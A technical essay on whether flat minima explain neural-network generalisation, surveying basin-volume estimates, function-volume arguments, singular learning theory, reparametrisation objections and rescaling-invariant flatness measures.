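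Their main measure of compression is the largest change in the output per unit change in the input, averaged over examples. Like Ma and Ying, they bound it using the trace under square loss, but they object that the factor ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ can dominate the bound. They trained 100 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. In some cases networks with a higher bound had lower sensitivity, although sharpness itself always correlated positively with sensitivity. Repeating the derivation at every layer and adding the results gave a bound that consistently rose with the matching measure of sensitivity. This layer-by-layer bound also applies better to a network's learned features than a first-layer bound, since it limits how much the output can change when the features at any depth change.

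Chen and colleagues also examined 181 pretrained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. After they corrected flatness and input sensitivity for scale, flatter networks were generally less sensitive to their inputs, apart from a few clusters of related models. Without the correction, the relationship disappeared. This extends Ma and Ying's finding to much larger and more varied networks, but it also confirms that the raw trace is a poor basis for comparing them.

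In Chen and colleagues' smaller networks, sharpness correlated more strongly with compression than with the generalisation gap, and flatter networks didn't always have better test accuracy. They suggest this is because the right amount of sensitivity depends on the task. A language model that answers questions about a long document shouldn't change its answer because of a typing error, but it must change it when the question is about a different fact. Compression helps if new examples differ from old ones mainly by noise, but does harm if they differ in small details that determine the answer. The pinched rings are an extreme case, because a tiny step across the gap changes the correct colour, so a network that is insensitive to small steps can't learn the rule.

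## The volume argument: wide basins are easier to find

The simplicity and margin arguments give reasons to expect a flat minimum to do well on new data, but they don't explain why training should end at one. According to the volume argument, training ends at flat minima because they fill far more of parameter space than sharp ones. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) describes this landscape, with good solutions in flat valleys and bad ones in sharp ravines.

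In many dimensions, a small difference in width becomes an enormous difference in volume. If one basin is 1% wider than another in each of two directions, its area is about 2% larger. If it is 1% wider in each of a million directions, its volume is 1.01^1,000,000, or about 10⁴³²¹, times as large. Huang and colleagues conclude that any optimiser has almost no chance of finding a bad minimum. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, with 11 gradient-based methods and two that don't use gradients. All 13 networks generalised far better than the linear model that scored 49% on CIFAR-10.

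This argument addresses only where training ends, not whether wide basins contain good solutions. It also treats training as a random search, but gradient descent is not random search. The chance of reaching a minimum depends on how many starting points lead to it, and many can lead to a tiny low-loss region if it lies at the bottom of a wide funnel. Many small basins can also take up more total space than one large basin.

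### Estimating the volume

In two dimensions, the area of a basin is π times the average of r², where r is the distance from the minimum to the edge in a random direction. For the long valley with curvatures 100 and 1, the average is 0.1, which gives the same area as before, 0.314. In n dimensions, the formula becomes

V = ωₙ · E[rⁿ]

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius one and E stands for the average over all directions. Huang and colleagues estimated this average from 3,000 random directions, measuring how far they could go before the training loss reached 0.1. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the basins of good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of poisoned ones.

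The difference in width is much smaller. Their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 had 269,722 parameters. If the SVHN network was the same size, 10,000 orders of magnitude in volume correspond to a factor of 10^(10,000/269,722), or about 1.09, in width, so the good basins were only about 9% wider per direction. With the roughly 11 million parameters of a standard ResNet-18, they would be only 0.2% wider.

The estimate is seriously flawed because the longest of the 3,000 radii decides the result. In a network of this size, a radius 1% longer than another counts about 10¹¹⁶⁷ times as much in the average. A small basin can therefore look large if one random direction happens to line up with a rare flat axis, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025).

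Usually, though, the estimate is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, explain that a random direction has a component along every axis of the basin, and the steep axes limit how far it extends. Suppose a basin extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 0.1 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius √(1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.316, but in almost every random direction the edge is only about 0.141 from the centre. With a million parameters, a typical estimate is too small by about 350,000 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling.

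The method also counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the basin, so it misses most of a curved valley. The true volume is often infinite. For example, if a pixel is blank in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the loss. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure a region by the probability that a network's random starting parameters fall inside it. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of drawing a network whose predictions nearly match the model's. That is about 39 bits per parameter, which is probably too high because the method tends to underestimate volume.

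### Better networks in smaller basins

Fan and colleagues tested whether the networks that generalise best have the widest basins. They trained networks on subsets of MNIST, from 60 images up to all 60,000, and then measured every network's basin using the training loss on just 60 images. The networks trained on only those 60 had the largest basins and the worst test accuracy. The mean and shortest distances to the basin's edge gave the same ranking, so the longest radius wasn't responsible for the result.

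They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, and with several architectures and training methods. The basin that training finds also shrinks steadily as the dataset grows. The table gives test accuracies for networks trained on a thousandth of the data and on all of it. Its last column shows how much the longest radius falls with each tenfold increase in data, with the loss computed on all the training data.

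| Dataset and network | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Test accuracy, all data | Fall in longest radius per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | 34% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | 42% |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters, so reducing the radius by 34% shrinks the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. That is four times the gap between good and poisoned minima on SVHN, but here the better network has the smaller basin. The exact rates depend heavily on the chosen loss limit.

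When the dataset stays the same, larger basins again go with higher test accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that smaller batches led to larger basins and higher test accuracy on MNIST. SAM also found larger basins than ordinary training, with modestly better accuracy. But the effect is weak. Among 50 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, the relation between volume and accuracy was noisy and depended on the problem and the amount of data.

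Both results can be true because the networks trained on more data learned from more labels. Any network that fits all 60,000 images also fits the 60, but few networks that fit the 60 also fit the rest. If training on the 60 images finds the widest basin, a network that must also fit the other 59,940 will usually lie in a narrower one, even though it does better on new images. With a fixed dataset, no network has extra labels to learn from, and a wide basin can still be a sign of a simpler solution.

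The counting bound from the simplicity argument allows for this, because it divides the number of bits by the number of examples. A network that takes 40 bits to specify and fits 60 examples is guaranteed a test error below 51%, while one that takes 5,000 bits and fits 60,000 examples is guaranteed a test error below 5.8%. The teacher perceptron was a similar case, since it was a sharp solution that made no errors.

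### What poisoning adds

These results weaken the evidence from poisoned networks. A poisoned network has to fit the poison examples as well as the training set, so we would expect it to have a smaller basin even if the extra labels were correct. Part of the difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude may therefore reflect the amount of data fitted rather than poor generalisation.

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of wrongly labelled data shrank the basins much more than the same amount of correct data. Adding only about 3% of wrongly labelled examples made a noticeable difference. They infer that most sharp minima generalise badly and a few generalise very well. This would explain why ordinary training never ends in a disastrous minimum, and why looking for sharper minima wouldn't help.

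Scherlis and Belrose tracked the volume during training for a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 3.4 million parameters. The poisoned version had the larger volume for much of the run and fell below the ordinary version only after about 30,000 steps, when its test loss also began to diverge. Its larger volume early in training therefore meant only that it had learned less.

The volume argument also has exceptions. On the swiss roll and on arithmetic modulo 97, Fan and colleagues sometimes found that the basin reached by training was smaller than the basins of networks trained on more data. They suggest that many small basins of the same kind might together fill more space. That is possible, but nobody has counted them, and the volume argument is hard to refute if it can always appeal to uncounted basins.

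### The volume of a whole function

One way to include all the basins is to measure the volume of a function. Many parameter settings, scattered over many basins, compute the same function f, and its volume is the probability P(f) that randomly drawn parameters compute it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use this probability in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* to explain why volumes differ so much.

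Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, 10 billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions. But some functions appeared repeatedly, and these were simple in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of outputs considerably. The researchers estimate that the probability of a random network computing a given function varies over 39 orders of magnitude across functions, although a sample of 10 billion can show only about ten of those orders directly.

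A function with probability P(f) can have a code of log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so the counting bound applies, with ln(1/P(f)) in place of B ln 2. With P(f) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 5,000 examples and α = 0.05, the bound guarantees a test error below about 4.7%. It doesn't depend on the shape of any single basin. But a large P(f) helps only if the function fits the data, and the most common functions in the small network gave the same output for almost every input.

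*Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) compared P(f) with local flatness. The networks were trained to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9 and cars from cats, and test accuracy was varied by adding wrongly labelled data. P(f), estimated with a method that treats the network as infinitely wide, tracked test accuracy closely. Sharpness, measured as the largest rise in loss near the minimum, tracked it much more loosely. With the optimisers Adam and Entropy-SGD, the relation between flatness and accuracy broke down in the fully connected networks, but the relation between P(f) and accuracy held. This supports function volume over local flatness as a predictor of generalisation, though the range of accuracies again came from wrong labels.

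P(f) explains ordinary training only if SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tests this by training between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points and counting how often each function appears. Zhang, Reid and colleagues report that these frequencies roughly matched those predicted from P(f). An exact match is unlikely. Scherlis and Belrose show that SGD doesn't sample parameters in proportion to volume within a single basin. They defend the idea that it samples in proportion to volume only for comparisons between basins.

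### Networks found by guessing

A more direct test replaces gradient descent with random guessing. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang et al. (2023) drew random parameters until the network classified every training example correctly. This is practical only with very few examples, but in that setting the guessed networks did about as well on test data as networks trained with SGD. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025), Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein later pointed to confounding factors in the experiment. In Peleg and Hein's own tests, guessing did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks.

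Alexander and colleagues proved that whether guessing succeeds depends on the architecture. They studied the problem of recovering a matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries, using a simplified network that computes the matrix as a product of weight matrices. The true matrix has low rank, so its rows are all combinations of a few patterns.

In a very wide network with random weights, the entries of the product of its weight matrices behave like independent random numbers. Fitting the measurements then gives no information about the rest of the matrix, and guessing weights at random does no better than ignoring the data. In a very deep network, the product is almost always close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same vector. If the true matrix also has rank one, guessing recovers it almost perfectly. The proof for deep networks covers only linear ones.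 In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, gradient descent did well in linear and tanh networks of every width tested. So volume favours good solutions when the functions typical of the architecture resemble the true one, and gradient descent can succeed even when volume doesn't help.

For networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more encouraging result. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d reproduces the true labels. Now draw a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly from all those that fit n training examples and have weights within a fixed range. Up to constants and logarithms, its error rate is at most about

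wdWD / n

The large network can contain the small one in a vast number of ways. In each layer, only the weights leading into the small network's w units, about wW of them, need to be close to particular values. Most of the layer's other weights, roughly W² of them, are free. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million parameters. The bound weakens as W grows, which is consistent with guessing failing in very wide networks.

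### Valleys instead of bowls

The minima of large networks tend to lie along valleys because these networks have more parameters than training examples to fit. In a network with one output, fitting each example exactly imposes one condition on the parameters, and each condition normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the solutions therefore form a surface with about 950,000 dimensions.

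*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to singular learning theory, criticises the usual broad-basin explanation for ignoring the Hessian's zero eigenvalues. If the basin is approximated by a bowl with the Hessian's curvature, its volume is infinite when some eigenvalues are zero. A common fix is to add a small number to every eigenvalue, but the estimated volume then depends mostly on that number. Reducing it from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the estimate by 10 for every zero eigenvalue. With 100,000 zero eigenvalues, the estimate increases by 100,000 orders of magnitude.

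Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the permitted loss e goes to zero. The table compares three loss surfaces with two parameters, u and v, each between −1 and 1. The first is a bowl, the second is a straight valley along v, and the third has two valleys that cross at the origin.

| Permitted loss e | Area for u² + v² | Area for u² | Area for u²v² |
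|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.04 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.004 | 0.0316 |

The area of the bowl is πe, so it shrinks in proportion to e. The valley's area is 4√e. For the crossing, u²v² ≤ e means |uv| ≤ √e, and integrating over the square gives an area of 4√e(1 + ½ ln(1/e)). The logarithm makes this area shrink slightly more slowly than the valley's. The Hessian is zero at the crossing point, so the area can't be estimated from the curvature there.

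In general, the volume scales as e^λ, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A bowl in N dimensions has λ = N/2, so the first surface in the table has λ = 1. The other two have λ = ½. If we allow a loss of about 1/n with n examples, specifying a point in the region takes roughly λ log₂ n bits plus a constant. With 60,000 examples, λ log₂ n is 15.9 bits for the bowl and 7.9 for the valley. So λ acts as half the effective number of parameters.

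Watanabe's theory also shows how the balance shifts with more data. For a learner that weighs all parameter settings by Bayes' rule, the preferred region is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × (average loss) + λ ln n

Suppose region A has λ = 10 but misses a detail, which raises its average loss by 0.1. Region B captures the detail and has λ = 100. The region with the lower score wins. With 600 examples, A scores about 124 and B about 640, so A wins. With 60,000 examples, A scores about 6,110 and B about 1,100, so the narrower, more accurate region wins, just as larger datasets led Fan and colleagues' networks into smaller basins.

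It is uncertain how much of this carries over to SGD, which doesn't follow Bayes' rule. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* describes this as the biggest source of doubt. The post also acknowledges that small Hessian eigenvalues are probably a useful guide in practice, and that λ is extremely hard to calculate for realistic networks.

Scherlis and Belrose used a measure of volume based on the network's predictions and found that it shrank at about the rate that λ = N/2 implies. This appears to favour the bowl, but measuring along random directions may produce the same rate even in the straight valley. Almost every line through the valley's minimum climbs the walls, and the distance it covers before the loss reaches e is proportional to √e. In N dimensions, the estimated volume then shrinks like e^(N/2), however many flat directions there are.

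### Discarding information

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* argues that one valley has more flat directions than another because its network discards more information. Each training example gives a gradient of the network's output with respect to the parameters. Moving the parameters at right angles to all these gradients leaves the outputs unchanged, to a first approximation. If k of the gradients are linearly independent, a network with N parameters has N − k flat directions. When some gradients are linear combinations of others, k is smaller, so there are more flat directions.

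This happens easily when two inputs produce the same values at some layer. The network computes the same thing for both from that layer on, so their gradients are the same for all later parameters and can differ only for earlier ones. If an earlier ReLU unit outputs zero for both inputs, the gradients for the weights leading into it are also zero for both.

For example, the network f(x) = a·max(0, wx + b) + c has four parameters. Suppose it must output 1 for both x = −1 and x = −2. With a = 1, w = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the hidden unit is active, and the gradients with respect to (a, w, b, c) are (1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, −2, 1, 1). These gradients are linearly independent, so there are two flat directions. With a = 1, w = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the hidden unit outputs zero for both inputs, and both gradients are (0, 0, 0, 1). There are then three flat directions, because a, w and b can all change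 slightly without changing either output.

The converse implication is weaker. A commenter on the post objected that dependent gradients may only mean that the training examples are redundant. In the post's own experiments, on networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the number of flat directions did little to predict which solution training would find. In further tests on very small datasets, networks with more spare parameters were less likely to end at a solution with extra flat directions.

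Discarding information helps a network predict new data only if the information is irrelevant to the label. A network trained on 60 handwritten digits can fit every label while ignoring most of what distinguishes a 4 from a 9, which leaves many of its parameters free to vary. With 60,000 digits, it has to keep more of those details, which makes its basin narrower and its predictions better.

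## The objection that one function can sit in a sharp or a flat minimum

The arguments so far rely on sharpness, which is how the training loss responds when the parameters move. But a network's test error depends only on the function it computes, and many parameter settings compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues showed that these settings can differ enormously in sharpness. Changing the parameters can take a network from a flat minimum to a sharp one without changing its predictions, so sharpness alone can't determine how well the network does on new data.

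### Rescaling the layers

The construction works because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c also multiplies its output by c. If we multiply the weights of one layer by c and divide those of the next layer by c, the two changes cancel.

The smallest example is the network a·max(0, bx), with a and b positive and one training example that asks for output 1 at input 1. The loss is 0.5(ab − 1)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum, and all of them compute the same function. The second derivatives in a and b are b² and a², so the trace of the Hessian is a² + b². On this curve one eigenvalue is zero, so the largest eigenvalue is also a² + b².

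| a | b | Trace and largest eigenvalue | Worst loss within radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 50 |

In a larger network, the second derivatives for the enlarged layer shrink by a factor of c² and those for the reduced layer grow by c². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is as large as we like. Rescaling can just as easily raise the worst loss within a fixed radius. Dinh and colleagues shrink one layer until the length of its weight vector is no more than the radius. The ball around the parameters then includes a point where that layer's weights are all zero and the network gives the same output for every input.

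The objection still applies if we require only most of the Hessian's eigenvalues to be small. In a deep network, we can shrink the weights in every layer except the smallest and enlarge that layer's weights to keep the function the same. If the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, this can make at least r − m eigenvalues arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues found no such construction for one measure that Keskar and colleagues had used, the worst loss within a randomly chosen subspace.

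### Basin volume and other coordinates

Basin volume fails in a different way, because it is infinite for every minimum. In the example, a loss below 0.005 means ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. For a given a, the permitted values of b span 0.2/a, so the part of the basin between a = 1 and a = A has an area of 0.2 ln A. Each tenfold increase in a adds another 0.46, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove the same for ReLU networks in general. This is a problem for the description-length argument, which favoured volume over the other measures. Scherlis and Belrose's probability measure is always finite, but it depends on the chosen distribution of starting parameters.

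Rescaling layers is only one way to change parameters. We can also replace the parameters θ with any other set of coordinates η that labels the same functions. With a single parameter, the curvature at a minimum then gets multiplied by (dθ/dη)². Suppose a loss has two minima with curvature 1, at θ = 0 and θ = 3, and we switch to the coordinate

η = θ√(θ² + 0.01)

which is one of a family that Dinh and colleagues use. Near θ = 0, η changes a tenth as fast as θ, so the curvature there becomes 100. Near θ = 3 it changes six times as fast, and the curvature becomes 0.028. Centring the formula on the other minimum reverses the ranking.

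Some changes of this kind are common in practice. Weight normalisation writes a list of weights as w = s·v/‖v‖ and trains the scale s and the vector v separately. Multiplying v by c > 0 leaves w unchanged but divides the curvature in v by c². Any minimum can therefore be made as sharp or as flat in v as we like without changing the function.

Measures of how smoothly the function depends on its inputs have the same problem, because they change with the coordinates chosen for the inputs. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every input gradient by 255.

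Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to a step in the original argument for flatness, which uses flatness as a stand-in for description length. A change of coordinates can alter flatness, but it leaves the description length unchanged because it transforms both distributions in Hinton and van Camp's Kullback–Leibler divergence together.

### Large weights under cross-entropy

Rescaling layers preserves the whole function, whereas enlarging a classifier's weights under cross-entropy changes its probabilities but none of its decisions. This second effect already appeared in Qiao and Wang's flat networks.

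For a logistic classifier, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. The Hessian is the average over examples of this factor multiplied by products of the input values, which training doesn't change. At a margin of 0.7, p is 0.67 and the factor is about 0.22. If we multiply the weights by ten, the margin becomes 7, p becomes 0.9991 and the factor falls to 0.0009. The decision boundary and test error stay the same, but the loss for this example is about 240 times flatter. The new classifier is, if anything, worse, because its loss on a test example that was wrong by a margin of 0.7 rises from 1.1 to 7.

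Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that the same happens in deep networks. At low loss, the Hessian is roughly a polynomial in the weights multiplied by an exponential that shrinks as the weights grow. Once the weights are large enough, the exponential shrinks faster than the polynomial grows, so the Hessian shrinks too. For a chain of three weights, each equal to w, with score w³ and loss exp(−w³), the trace of the Hessian is 3w⁴exp(−w³), which falls from 1.1 at w = 1 to 0.016 at w = 2.

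Weight decay often improves test accuracy, but by this reasoning it should also lead to sharper solutions, because it keeps the weights small. Granziol tested this first with logistic regression on MNIST, using 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation.

| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Largest eigenvalue | Mean eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | 0.0132 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 | 0.0153 |
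| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | 0.0171 |

The curvature of the penalty is too small to explain the rise. The gain in accuracy was only 30 images, but it was larger in a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, where weight decay raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.7%. The Frobenius norm of that network's Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues) rose from 0.12 to 0.16. In a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, the norm doubled from 0.01 to 0.02. Granziol also reports that an adaptive optimiser with weight averaging generalised better than SGD on CIFAR-100, even though its solution was 30 times sharper.

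I find this more damaging in practice than layer rescaling, because the sharper solutions came from ordinary training. It is a reason not to compare the raw curvature of networks whose weights differ in size, but flatness may still matter among equally confident networks. In *A Function Centric Perspective On Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams (2025) reached a related conclusion, that sharper minima can reflect more suitable inductive biases, especially with regularisation.

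The same effect can misdirect a method that seeks flat minima. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* reports that in language tasks, sharpness-aware minimisation mainly changes the statistics of the network's output scores and does little to improve the function's geometry.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Rescaling layers can make a minimum as sharp as we like, but can flatten it only to a limited extent. On the curve ab = 1, the trace a² + b² never falls below 2ab = 2. More generally, if two layers contribute A and B to the trace, rescaling changes their sum to A/c² + Bc², which is never below 2√(AB).

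Flatness might still be sufficient for good generalisation, even if it isn't necessary. Rescaling layers can place a function that generalises well at a sharp minimum, which shows only that good generalisation doesn't require flatness. A counterexample to sufficiency would be a function that generalises badly at a very flat minimum, and rescaling layers doesn't produce one.

General changes of coordinates can produce a flat minimum that generalises badly. If we stretch the coordinates around a network that has memorised wrong labels, its minimum becomes as flat as we like, but its errors remain. Lengthening v does the same under weight normalisation, which people do use in training, so a defender can't dismiss the example by saying that nobody trains in coordinates designed for this purpose. With cross-entropy, no change of coordinates is needed, since Qiao and Wang's networks fit random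 labels at arbitrarily flat points in the usual coordinates.

The defence is stronger under squared loss, but still limited. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* shows that, in two-layer networks with several inputs, the amount of data flat solutions need to generalise grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Flatness could therefore be sufficient in principle but guarantee very little for an image with 3,072 colour values.

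### What training can reach

Another reply is that networks at absurdly rescaled minima don't occur in practice. The example partly supports this. If gradient descent takes very small steps, a² − b² stays constant throughout training, so a network that starts with a and b of similar size ends near (1, 1). But small steps also preserve a large initial imbalance, so a network that starts at (10, 0.05) ends near (10, 0.1). Larger steps remove extreme imbalances. At a step size of 0.03, for example, a minimum is stable only if its largest eigenvalue is below about 67, which rules out (10, 0.1).

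Noise may have a similar effect. According to a 2026 summary by IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, SGD in deep linear networks converges to the same level of sharpness from very different starting levels. The structure of the noise in the data determines that level. This makes arbitrary rescalings less of a worry, but the final sharpness then partly reflects the noise rather than how good the function is.

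Training does not always fix the scale of the weights either. In networks with normalised layers, multiplying the weights by c leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the gradient by c and the curvature by c². If we also multiply the step size by c², training passes through exactly the same functions. Two people could train identical predictors, one with weights ten times larger and a step size a hundred times larger, and find curvatures that differ by a factor of 100. *Position (2025)*, a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, proves a version of this for complete training runs. A run with a constant step size and constant weight decay computes the same predictor at every step as a run with an exponentially growing step size and suitably adjusted weight decay. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can differ by orders of magnitude between the two runs, even though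 the test error is the same. In this case, the curvature multiplied by the step size is the same for both runs, so it is a better basis for comparison than curvature alone.

Granziol defends curvature against Dinh and colleagues differently, by pointing out that rescaling can also change the size and direction of the gradient, yet gradient descent works well. In the example, the gradient has length 0.56 at (1, 0.5) and length 5 at (10, 0.05), though the function is the same at both points. The argument is a fair warning against dismissing everything that depends on coordinates. But gradient descent needs only a direction in which the loss falls, and the gradient gives one in any coordinates. A flatness measure has to rank different functions, and a change of coordinates can reverse the ranking.

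### Letting a prior choose the coordinates

The prior in the PAC-Bayes bound already provides a reference for distance in parameter space. If weights of size 1 are typical under the prior and weights of size 100 are not, then (1, 1) has a higher prior density than (100, 0.01), even though both give the same function. The rough form of the bound from the simplicity argument, ‖θ‖√(T/n), is 50 times larger at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). This is not a problem, because we can rescale the layers to the better version of the same function before applying the bound.

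The reply works for the theorem, but it doesn't explain why one prior should suit real problems better than another, and the same bell-shaped prior would favour different functions if it were defined in different coordinates. The reply also changes the claim from one about flatness alone to one about flatness relative to the prior. Granziol discusses a related proposal by Smith and Le, who compare each Hessian eigenvalue λ with the strength γ of the weight decay. A change of units affects λ and γ equally, so the ratio λ/γ stays the same. Granziol objects that γ stays fixed in practice, so rescaling the layers does change the ratio.

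### Repaired measures

Several researchers have kept the idea of flatness but changed the measure so that rescaling no longer affects it. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* multiplies the curvature of one layer by the size of its weights:

κ = Σₛₜ (wₛ·wₜ) Tr(Hₛₜ)

Here wₛ is the list of weights leading into unit s of the layer, and Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights of units s and t. A lower κ means a flatter minimum. In the example, the output layer's only weight is a, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to a is b², so κ = a²b² = 1 at every minimum.

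Relative flatness doesn't change when we rescale whole layers. It also doesn't change when we rescale single units, except those that produce the features entering the chosen layer. Standardising these features by their spread over the training set removes this exception. In linear regression with squared loss, the ordinary Hessian doesn't depend on the weights, so every solution is equally flat by that measure. Relative flatness is instead a constant times ‖w‖², which is the usual weight-decay penalty.

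κ is linked to the generalisation gap only at a local minimum, and again only if the data are representative and the labels stay constant under small changes to the features. Petzka and colleagues tested the label condition on synthetic data, using 100 datasets of 500 examples at each of several distances between the classes. When labels were not locally constant, κ did not correlate with the generalisation gap. The general bound is also weak, because with m features and n examples it shrinks only as n^(−2/(4+m)). For 64 features and 50,000 examples this factor is 0.73, although real data may be far more representative than the worst case the bound allows for.

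Normalised and adaptive sharpness instead let each parameter move in proportion to its own size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, describe adaptive sharpness as the most prominent of the measures designed to ignore reparametrisation. In its worst-case form, it is the largest value of

L(θ + δ) − L(θ), subject to Σ (δᵢ/θᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

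for a chosen ρ. For small ρ, this equals ρ² at every minimum of the example. The measure handles any change that multiplies individual weights by positive constants and leaves the function alone. It assumes that a weight's size is the right unit for moving it. A weight of exactly zero can't move at all, and the measure generally changes if we mix the parameters, for example by rotating the axes.

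Neither repair removes the effect of confidence. For a logistic classifier with a single weight, both measures are proportional to m²p(1 − p). The tenfold scaling from m = 0.7 to m = 7 lowers this quantity from 0.109 to 0.045, a factor of 2.4 instead of 240, but both measures still tend to zero as the weight grows further.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes the symmetries before measuring anything. All the parameter settings that a chosen group of symmetries connects become one point in a new space, called the quotient, and quotient flatness is the trace of the Hessian in that space:

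Flat([θ]) = Tr(Hess L([θ])) = average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

The gradient here is the gradient of the network's output with respect to position in the quotient. The second equality requires squared loss and a network that fits the training data exactly. In the example, setting k = ab turns the curve ab = 1 into the single point k = 1, and the loss is 0.5(k − 1)².

The method can handle any smooth symmetry in principle, but removing the symmetries only determines which parameter settings count as the same. The method also needs a rule for measuring the distance between different functions in the quotient. Suppose the training example's target output is 10 instead of 1. The curvature at the minimum is still 1 if distance is measured in k, but it is 100 if distance is measured in ln k.

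Miyagawa then follows Ma and Ying's argument from flatness to small input gradients, and adds a bound on flatness itself. If SGD with step size η and batches of B examples is stable near the solution, quotient flatness is at most 2B/η. However, the theorem covers a form of SGD that takes its steps in the quotient. In the example, an ordinary gradient step changes k by an amount proportional to a² + b², so it changes the function 50 times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). Ordinary SGD therefore treats equivalent networks differently, and the bound doesn't directly apply to it.

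The equality above also fails for cross-entropy, which adds another term. Swapping hidden units is a symmetry too, but the theory doesn't hold at the singular points that networks with identical units create in the quotient. The bound on test error assumes that nearly all new inputs lie close to training inputs. Miyagawa tested it on two-layer networks with four inputs and 25 training examples, and chose every test input to lie within 0.15 of a training input. All 28 networks that interpolated the training data satisfied the bound, as they had to if the theorem's assumptions held.

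### A proxy that changes when the predictions don't

Approximating a repaired measure can remove its invariance. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines the last-layer formula that Walter and colleagues used to separate confidence from the position of the boundary. The formula is an upper bound on the exact κ. It multiplies ‖W‖², where W contains one row of weights per class, by factors that depend only on the features and the probabilities.

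Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the class scores equally, so the probabilities and the exact κ stay the same, but the proxy ‖W‖² changes. With two classes, one feature and rows 1 and −1, ‖W‖² is 2. Adding 10 to both rows raises it to 202. The common convention of setting one class's row to zero gives rows of 2 and 0, which doubles ‖W‖² from 2 to 4. Opazo proves that this convention doubles the proxy on average for any number of classes. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the proxy solves the problem and gives the lowest value among all the equivalent versions of W.

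This matters when the proxy is used in training. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data. They used the proxy to push networks away from flat solutions and found that generalisation came later. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair made identical predictions, but one had shifted rows that made its proxy 100 times larger. After a single training step with the proxy in the objective, the predictions differed in every pair. With the centred version, they still matched almost to the limit of numerical precision.

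The shifts were deliberately extreme. In five ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the uncentred proxy was at first only 10–12% larger than the centred one, and the gap closed during training. In longer CIFAR-10 runs, training against flatness with the original proxy lowered accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and it recovered after Opazo removed the penalty. But the runs didn't consistently show the effect of interest, a delay after memorisation, so it remains unclear whether flatness is necessary for generalisation in these networks.

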